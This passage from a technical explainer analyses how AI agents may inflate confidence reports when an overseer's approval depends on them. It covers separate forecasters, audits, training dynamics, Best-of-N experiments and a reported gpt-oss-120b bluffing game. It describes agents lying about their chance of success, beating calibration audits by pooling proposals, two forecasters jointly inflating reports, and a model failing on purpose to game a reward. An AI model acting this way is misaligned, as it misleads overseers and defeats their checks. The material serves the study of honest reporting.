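Oesterheld and Conitzer's result doesn't cover an agent that also values approval for its own sake. If approval is worth an extra 0.09, an agent that receives the overseer's own gains and losses wants approval at any belief above 0.31, rather than only above the break-even point of 0.4. Paying the agent nine times those amounts raises the threshold to 0.39, because the gap below break-even is inversely proportional to the payments. Increasing the accuracy weight ninefold would have less effect. The range of beliefs at which the agent inflates its report would shrink only from 0.3 to 0.1, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the weight.

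### A forecaster that gains nothing from approval

The overseer can leave the agent's stake unchanged and get the forecast from a second agent. The first agent proposes the action and carries it out, while the second forecasts whether it will succeed and earns only an accuracy score. Approval has no value to the forecaster, so the overseer can base approval on the forecast in any way and still expect an honest report.

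Lovén and colleagues list role separation and commitment as two ways to keep reports honest without giving up the best choice of action. Under either, the agent loses some autonomy, because an honest report will sometimes lead to a refusal.

A forecaster may still have a stake in approval, for example because it is a copy of the acting model or because a shared reward trains both. If 1% of the approval value reaches the forecaster, its stake is 0.0009, and with the bar at 0.4 it inflates its reports when its belief is between 0.37 and 0.4. That range is still a tenth as wide as it was with the full stake, so separation has to be nearly complete before inflated reports become rare. But the remaining exaggerations are small, and the overseer's average loss from wrong approvals falls to 1% of what it was. Imperfect separation can therefore be good enough for deciding which actions to approve.

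The forecaster may also know less than the acting agent. In the earlier example of a hundred actions, if it can't tell the actions with a 0.9 chance of success from those with a 0.5 chance, it honestly reports 0.7 for all of them. It could ask the acting agent, but that agent wants approval and earns no accuracy score, so it can exaggerate without penalty.

Separation doesn't solve that problem either if the overseer sees only the outcomes of approved actions. Like the earlier agent that placed no value on approval, the forecaster can still gain by influencing whether it receives a score.

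Commitment means keeping a single agent but binding it to honesty in advance, and a voluntary promise wouldn't be enough. Lovén and Tarkoma show that an agent choosing its reporting strategy before it learns its belief would still choose the same inflated reports, because the best strategy overall is to give the best report for each belief. With the bar at 0.7 and beliefs spread evenly, the agent gains an average of 0.018 per proposal by lying.

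Both sides could still benefit from an enforceable promise. If the overseer lowered the bar to 0.4 in return for honesty, it would approve the same actions as before, and the agent's accuracy score would improve by 0.009 per proposal because it would no longer lie. But with the bar at 0.4, agents with beliefs between 0.1 and 0.4 would gain by breaking the promise. Lovén and Tarkoma therefore assume an enforcement mechanism that blocks or cancels dishonest reports. They don't explain how to build one, which is difficult when nobody else can observe the agent's belief.

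### Forecasters in competition

Rubi Hudson has proposed making forecasters compete in a zero-sum game when their predictions guide a decision. Two forecasters report on the same action, and each earns its own accuracy score minus the other's.

Suppose both forecasters have the same belief p and the second reports it truthfully. If the first reports r and the overseer approves the action, the first expects a score of −(r − p)², because the uncertainty term p(1 − p) affects both forecasters' scores equally and cancels. An honest forecaster therefore expects zero whether the overseer approves or refuses, even if only approved actions are scored, so it can't gain by influencing the decision. With a single forecaster, adding a constant to the score could produce this balance for at most two beliefs, but subtracting the rival's score does so for every belief. The same cancellation stops forecasters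 from steering the overseer towards actions that are easy to predict.

This depends on both forecasters having the same information. Suppose the overseer picks the action with the higher average forecast. Both forecasters know one action has a 0.7 chance of success. The second forecaster believes the other action has a 0.75 chance, but the first knows its chance is only 0.5. If the first honestly reports 0.5, the overseer picks the 0.7 action and neither forecaster earns anything.

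If the first forecaster reports 0.66 for the worse action instead, the average forecast for it rises to 0.705 and the overseer picks it. The first forecaster expects to gain about 0.037, because 0.66 is still closer to the truth than its rival's 0.75. It also earns more if the action fails than if it succeeds. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against this in their analysis of several experts, concluding that experts must not be able to "short-sell" the principal's project. When both forecasters have the same information and report honestly, neither earns more if the action fails.

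The scheme can also fail if both forecasters value approval. Suppose both believe the probability is 0.3, approval is worth 0.09 to each, and the overseer approves only if both report at least 0.4. If both report 0.3, neither gains by lying alone, because the overseer still won't approve. But if both report 0.4, their scores cancel and each gains 0.09. Either could then raise its score by 0.01 by reporting 0.3, but it would lose the approval. Honest reporting and joint inflation are therefore both stable, but the forecasters prefer to inflate, and they can do so without agreeing to in advance.

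Giving the forecasters opposite stakes doesn't make honesty optimal. Suppose the second forecaster gains 0.09 from a refusal and believes an action has a 0.6 chance of success. It can block the action by reporting just under 0.4, which lowers its expected accuracy score by about 0.04, less than it gains from the refusal.

### Audits and punishment

An overseer that can't change the payments for individual reports may be able to check many of them together and punish the agent if they look inflated. In the test that Lovén and colleagues use to compare success rates with reported probabilities, the overseer raises an alarm if the rate falls below the midpoint between the reported probability and the lower one that it suspects. By Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average is likely to stray, the chance of either a false alarm or a missed lie is at most

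e^(−nΔ²/2)

where n is the number of scored actions and Δ is the inflation. To detect an inflation of 0.1 with a 5% chance of each error, about 600 outcomes are enough. The bound is cautious. If the agent reports 0.7 and the true chance is 0.6, a normal approximation gives about 240.

Reports of exactly 1 are easier to check, because a single failure contradicts them. If the true chance of success is 0.9, the probability of seeing no failure falls below 5% after 29 actions. Lovén and colleagues find that the number of actions needed to detect a gap Δ between such a report and the true chance grows with 1/Δ, instead of 1/Δ² as for reports well away from 0 and 1.

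The overseer may also notice inflation before it sees any outcomes. With the bar at 0.7 and beliefs spread evenly, 30% of the reports are exactly 0.7 and none fall between 0.4 and 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma describe a similar test for several agents reporting at once. Many reports at exactly the same value show that agents are inflating, but if all the reports are higher by a similar amount, the proposals may be better. The test requires the overseer to know how honest reports would be distributed, and it doesn't identify which reports at 0.7 are inflated.

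An agent that expects an audit of average calibration could respond by reporting its average chance of success for every action, like the agent that reported 0.7 for all hundred. Lovén and colleagues point out that if that average met the approval threshold, the overseer would approve every action.

A less extreme version works in the example with the bar at 0.7. The agent reports 0.7 whenever its belief is between about 0.49 and 0.91. Actions in this range succeed 70% of the time on average, so the agent passes the audit. It has to understate its probabilities for some good proposals to balance the weak ones, but it still gains about 0.013 per proposal compared with honesty. It would gain 0.018 by lying without an audit, so the audit removes less than a third of the benefit. With the audit, the bar also no longer works as the overseer intended, because agents with beliefs between 0.4 and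 0.49 stop inflating their reports and the overseer wrongly refuses them.

To catch this, the overseer needs to estimate each action's chance of success separately, perhaps by running the same action many times in a test copy. In their experiments, Lovén and colleagues compare reports with the true probability for each task rather than relying on averages alone.

The overseer also needs a punishment large enough to deter inflation once it can detect it. If the agent hasn't adapted to the audit, actions reported at 0.7 succeed 55% of the time. By the same bound, the overseer needs about 270 of these actions to detect the difference, which takes roughly 890 proposals. By then, lying has earned the agent about 16 more than honesty would have. An honest agent gains about 0.027 per proposal from approvals, so the overseer would have to withhold approval for about 590 proposals to cancel the benefit.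 An agent that cares less about the future would need a longer ban. The overseer would also punish about one honest agent in twenty by mistake.

Lovén and Tarkoma expect that a credible threat to withdraw autonomy would reduce the effective value of approval, especially for a patient agent, but they don't solve the repeated game. The threat also works only on an agent that values later approvals. With the fine of 0.15 for each approved failure, the overseer doesn't have to wait long for evidence or judge whether a report was honest, and the agent can't escape the fine by mixing weak proposals with strong ones.

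## Do language models and people inflate reports when approval depends on them?

A language model may never compare payoffs the way the agent in the earlier examples does. In that case, the theory applies only if training shifts the model's reports towards those with higher payoffs.

### Training without calculation

Policy-gradient methods, a standard way to train a model on rewards, sample outputs from the model and make the better-paid ones more likely. Lovén and colleagues ask what such a method does to a model that already reports its beliefs, give or take some random noise. Write the report as μ + ε, where training can shift the centre μ and the noise ε averages zero. Under the Brier score and a step rule, the average payoff is, up to a constant,

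γ · Pr(μ + ε ≥ bar) − β · (μ − p)²

The accuracy term has zero slope at the truthful centre, μ = p. The chance of approval still rises with μ there, because a higher centre lifts more of the noisy reports over the approval threshold. The total payoff therefore slopes upward at μ = p, however small the approval stake, so truthful reporting is not a *stationary point* and a training step from it raises the centre.

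The size of the shift depends heavily on the noise. With a belief of 0.5, a bar of 0.7, a stake ratio of 0.09 and bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the centre rises from 0.5 to about 0.67 before it stops. If the standard deviation is 0.05, it stops at about 0.5001, even though a centre of 0.74 would earn more. In that case almost none of the noisy reports reach the bar, so training gets almost no signal that clearing it would earn more.

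Lovén and colleagues prove the result for the Brier score and any approval rule that isn't constant and never falls as the report rises. They assume the noise is symmetric, can take any value and has a log-concave density, which gives it a single peak and thin tails. The calculation above needs only noise that averages zero, can take any value and keeps its shape when the centre moves.

Reported probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, though, so noise changes shape near the ends of the scale. Lovén and colleagues give an example with a belief of 0.2, a bar of 0.7 and bell-shaped noise of width 0.15, with everything outside the scale cut off. Cutting off the reports below 0 raises the average report to about 0.23, so a lower centre would reduce the Brier loss. This downward effect balances the upward effect of approval at a stake ratio of about 7.61. A calculating agent would inflate its report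 at any ratio above 0.25, but between 0.25 and 7.61, a training step from the truthful centre lowers the reports. For one family of beta distributions, which are defined only between 0 and 1, the two effects balance at a ratio of about 4.81.

A language model that writes its confidence as text also picks among written numbers rather than shifting a central value, which can make inflation easier to learn. Suppose it believes 0.5 and writes 0.5 on 99 attempts out of 100 and 0.7 on the other one. With the same bar and stake, writing 0.7 earns 0.05 more on average than writing 0.5, so training makes 0.7 more likely, even though 0.6 would earn less than either. If the model never writes 0.7, training can't reinforce it.

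Lovén and colleagues prove something similar for evolutionary selection, where each report becomes more or less common according to its payoff. If every report is present at the start, the population concentrates on the one with the highest payoff. If all the initial reports lie below the point where approval begins to rise, the population settles on the truthful report. Under a step rule, which grants approval only at or above a threshold, gradual improvement can also stop at the truthful report, because every report between the belief and the threshold earns less.

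Developers often penalize a model for drifting too far from a reference model. If the reference reports truthfully and never changes, a strong enough penalty keeps the inflation small. But some methods replace the reference with the latest model after each round. In that case, Lovén and colleagues expect the penalty to slow the drift but not prevent it.

### Choosing the best of 32 answers

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions with Best-of-N selection, in which a model answers the same question N times and a formula picks the answer with the highest score. They did not train the model or tell it about the incentives. The main model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with public weights.

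The 100 tasks covered arithmetic (40), factual knowledge (30) and programming (30), half easy and half hard in each group. For each task, Lovén and colleagues estimated the true chance of success from the model's accuracy on 20 separate attempts. They used the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words and symbols it produced as its report. They had first asked the model to state its confidence, but in that run it gave a probability of 1 for 93% of the selected answers and 0.95 for the rest.

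Each answer then received a score:

(stake ratio, if r ≥ bar) − (r − x)²

where x is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The experiment varied N from 1 to 32, the stake ratio from 0 to 4 and the bar among 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With five random seeds, that makes 540 configurations, all drawing on the same 16,000 answers.

All five predictions passed. The table compares the results with a control that replaced the formula with a random pick. Cohen's d measures effect size as the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data.

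| Prediction | Result with the formula | Result with a random pick |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for approval raises the Brier loss | up by 0.113, or 41% (d = 1.10) | no effect (d = −0.02) |
| Inflation grows with the stake ratio | grows, then stays flat from a ratio of 1 | no trend |
| On tasks with a true chance below the bar, reports gather just above it | 65.8% of reports within 0.1 above a bar of 0.7 | 19.2% |
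| Inflation is larger on tasks with a true chance below the bar | much larger (d = 5.35) | much larger (d = 6.47) |
| With no reward for approval, selection lowers the Brier loss | down by 0.277, or 50% (d = 1.31) | no significant effect |

The largest effect, 5.35, provides the least evidence about incentives because it persists when the selection is random. The model was already overconfident on hard tasks before any selection. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the figure is too high anyway because they computed it over individual answers instead of tasks.

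All five predictions passed again when the whole experiment was repeated on two other models, gemma2:9b and yi:9b. The reward for approval raised the Brier loss on both, with an effect size (d) of 0.76 on gemma2:9b and 1.06 on yi:9b. The increase in inflation with the stake ratio was statistically weaker on both than on the main model.

### What the selection formula settles in advance

Three of the five results could not have gone in the opposite direction because of how the formula selects a report from each set of 32 answers. It chooses between the answer with the lowest Brier loss below the bar and the one with the lowest Brier loss at or above it. Raising the stake ratio can only switch the choice from the first to the second, so neither the selected report nor its Brier loss can fall. With no reward for approval, the formula selects the answer with the lowest Brier loss of all 32, so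 its loss can't exceed that of the single answer used for comparison.

The plateau also follows from the formula. A Brier loss always lies between 0 and 1, so once approval is worth more than 1, any answer that meets the approval bar scores better than any that doesn't. The model affects only the sizes of these effects and whether its 32 answers fall on both sides of the bar. Repeating the experiment on more models can test those two things, but not the direction of the effects, which the formula determines.

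The formula also uses the outcome to choose between answers. If two answers both come with a report of 0.9 and only one is correct, the correct one has a Brier loss of 0.01 and the wrong one 0.81, so the formula picks the correct one. No forecaster could do this before the outcome, yet it contributes to the 50% fall in the last row of the table. A reward for approval can make the formula pick a wrong answer over a correct one. With an approval bar of 0.7, a correct answer reported at 0.65 loses 0.1225 and misses the bar, while a wrong one reported at 0.75 loses 0.5625 but clears it, so the formula picks the wrong answer at any stake ratio above 0.44. Some of the rise in Brier loss may therefore come from worse answers and not from inflated reports.

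In Lovén and colleagues' study, the selection comes after the outcomes, among answers whose outcomes differ, so using actual outcomes can introduce bias. They argue that it adds only noise, because the best report for a given chance of success is the same either way, but that reasoning applies to an agent choosing a report before the outcome. Scoring each report against the estimated chance of success would avoid the problem, and they list this as a control they didn't run.

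The reported probabilities depend heavily on the formula used to select them. One version ignored the outcomes and estimated the accuracy loss from the report itself, as r(1 − r). This favoured extreme reports, and the average selected report rose to 0.958. On tasks with a true chance below the bar of 0.7, only 2.5% of reports fell between 0.7 and 0.8. Another version never ranked a lower report above a higher one among answers that cleared the bar, and the clustering just above the bar reversed at the bars of 0.5 and 0.7.

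The tasks also include few of the most interesting cases. The theory predicts that lies are most tempting and carry the smallest penalty when an agent's chance of success is just below the approval threshold. The model's estimated chance of success was below 0.5 on 71 of the 100 tasks and at least 0.9 on 26, which leaves only three in between.

The experiment shows that a system that chooses among samples with such a formula gives inflated reports, even though the model behind them hasn't changed. It doesn't show whether a model trained on the two payments would learn to inflate its reports, a question Lovén and colleagues leave open. Answering it would require training copies of one model with and without the approval payment, then comparing their reports on new tasks.

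### Training on accuracy alone

Several groups have already run half of that comparison by training models on a proper score with no reward for approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it doesn't penalize guessing and ignores the model's stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that this often makes calibration worse. The paper's method, RLCR, adds the Brier term to the reward and improves calibration.

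RLCR's reward is a Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for success, as in Othman and Sandholm's scheme for a single expert. A model that reports its confidence truthfully again expects a reward of p², where p is its chance of answering correctly, so it can also increase its expected reward by finding better answers.

The choice of score matters more here than it did for a fixed action, because the model also chooses its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why RLCR avoids the log score. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus a log score, a model that gives a deliberately wrong answer and reports 0 gets a total reward of 0. An honest attempt with a 0.5 chance of success has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. When its chance of success is below about 0.65, the model does better by failing on purpose. The *Guide* says the Brier score closes this loophole because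 its penalty is bounded, but this also depends on how heavily the penalty is weighted. If the Brier penalty counted double, deliberate failure would again have a higher expected reward than any attempt with a chance of success below 0.5.

*RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward, correctness minus the Brier penalty, and draws on the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning as well as with its final answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a version for models that choose from a list of options. The model samples an option a, to which it gave probability π_a, and receives c_a − π_a, where c_a is 1 if the option was right and 0 if not. Averaged over the samples, the policy gradient is

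Σ ∇π_a · (c_a − π_a) = −½ ∇ Σ (c_a − π_a)²

which is half the gradient that would reduce the Brier loss directly. If the reward were simply c_a, training would push all the probability onto the likeliest option, much as the linear score pushes reports to 0 or 1. *Narrow Decision Models* accordingly expects overconfidence from that reward.

A developer can also skip the sampling. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model on the Brier loss averaged over the confidence values it might write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. *ConfTuner* proves that, with no other payments, this loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value closest to its true chance of being correct. An approval payment that subtracted 0.09 from the loss for every value of 0.7 or more would recreate the earlier step-rule example. On questions that the model gets right half the time, perfect training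 would then make it write 0.7 every time.

Whether real training would get that far is an empirical question. The success of accuracy rewards makes that outcome more plausible by showing that training can move stated confidence towards whatever number earns the most reward.

### When confidence decides who does the work

Arghal and colleagues also put a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the role of their fee-earning agent. It played the first round of a two-round game in which a user either delegates a task to the agent or does it herself. The model earned 0.10 for each delegated task. It learned its chance of success, either 0.85 or 0.15, privately from the prompt, then reported one of those two numbers. The user was a mathematical rule that would want to delegate only if the chance of success was above 0.60.

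The model reported 0.85 on 56% of the tasks where it had the information that its chance was 0.15. It almost never understated its chance, reporting 0.85 on 98% of the tasks where that figure was correct. These results come from 3,999 valid answers across 100 combinations of the user's opinion of the agent and the importance of the current round.

Because the prompt states the true probability, poor self-knowledge can't explain the lies. The prompt's wording might, since it called the model "STRATEGIC" and said that a strategic agent's signal need not match the truth, which comes close to permission to lie. But the lying also depended on the payoffs. With the label unchanged, the share of hard tasks on which the model bluffed rose by about 15 percentage points when the weight on the current round increased from 0.05 to 0.65.

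The model also lied less than the theory predicts. When claiming 0.85 every time was the only equilibrium and the current round mattered most, the model claimed 0.85 on 72% of hard tasks. Its stated expectations help explain the difference, since it put the chance that the user would accept a high report at 68% on average when she was certain to accept. The overall bluffing rate also ranged from 56% to 86% across five wordings of the prompt, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

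In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 0.822 and its accuracy 0.726, a gap of 0.096. Inside the game, the gap doubled to 0.192. The difference in average confidence between correct and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139, so the reports became less useful for telling them apart. When the model reported 0.90 or higher, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% inside. The wider gap may not all be exaggeration, because a longer and more distracting prompt can also make the answers worse.

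Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who takes the agent's reports in the first experiment at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how often the agent lies, 71% of that loss would remain, because she could no longer use a report of 0.85 to tell good tasks from bad ones.

These experiments do not test the conflict with a proper score, because the model received no payment for accuracy. Adding such a payment to the first experiment would not make it a demanding test. With only two possible reports, every lie is 0.7 away from the truth and incurs a Brier penalty of 0.49. If the user could score every report, an accuracy weight above about 0.2 would outweigh the fee in a single round. A proper score barely deters small lies near a bar, but the model could not tell lies that small.

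Several systems use an agent's confidence to decide what a human reviews, but estimate it without asking the agent. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a simple classifier scores each answer from the model's internal activity. Answers that score above a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a reviewer. The threshold depends on how accurate the automated answers must be. *LoMASA* (2026), a sales assistant that prepares quotes for businesses, uses the probabilities the model assigns to its options. It passes uncertain cases first to a slower model and then to a human.

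Zhao and Pandey (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, have a second model score each action an agent proposes. They measure how well a score separates right actions from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On difficult coding tasks, the agent's own stated confidence reached 0.598, and the second model's score reached 0.825. When the lowest-scoring half of the actions went to human review, accuracy among the rest rose by 5 to 30 percentage points, depending on the test.

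That is a practical reason to prefer a separate score, even if the agent has no incentive to lie. A separate score also removes the agent's most direct way to inflate the number, since the agent no longer chooses it. But if developers later train the agent on whether its actions pass, it could learn to write actions that the second model rates highly, whether or not they work. The classifier in *Confidence scores for gated automation* reads a model whose weights stay fixed, so this can't happen unless someone retrains the model.

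*Act or Escalate?* instead trains models on worked examples that show when it is best to hand over to a human. This training doesn't pay models for approval, so they gain nothing by inflating their reports.

### People and deployed systems

All of these experiments test models, and people might respond differently to the same payments. They may dislike lying or worry about their reputation, and the payoff formula includes neither. The first experiment by Arghal and colleagues would be easy to adapt for people. An experimenter could privately tell each participant the true chance of success, pay them for their report using a Brier score, and add a bonus if the report clears a bar. With a bar of 0.7 and a stake ratio of 0.09, the theory predicts that participants told 0.5 will report 0.7 and that those told 0.3 will report truthfully. A participant who dislikes lying would need a larger bonus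 to inflate a report. Risk aversion can distort reports even without a bonus, so the experiment would need a comparison group paid only by the score.

The human evidence that Lovén and colleagues cite is about the people who judge AI systems. In a preregistered study of 3,075 people, a majority came to prefer a flattering AI because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. If the people who rate a model's answers also prefer confident ones, their ratings reward confidence. However, the study measured a preference for affirmation, which isn't quite the same as a preference for high probabilities.

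Training on human ratings usually includes no proper score and rewards only approval, which favours sounding sure. The overconfidence it produces therefore doesn't demonstrate a conflict between approval payments and accuracy scores. Lovén and colleagues make the same distinction, and expect the conflict to appear once developers add a score for accuracy.

None of these studies examines a deployed system trained with rewards for both accuracy and approval. *Narrow Decision Models* mentions a model called Jev, which TypeSafe trained with what it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. TypeSafe hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't check whether the reward also depends on what users do with the reports.
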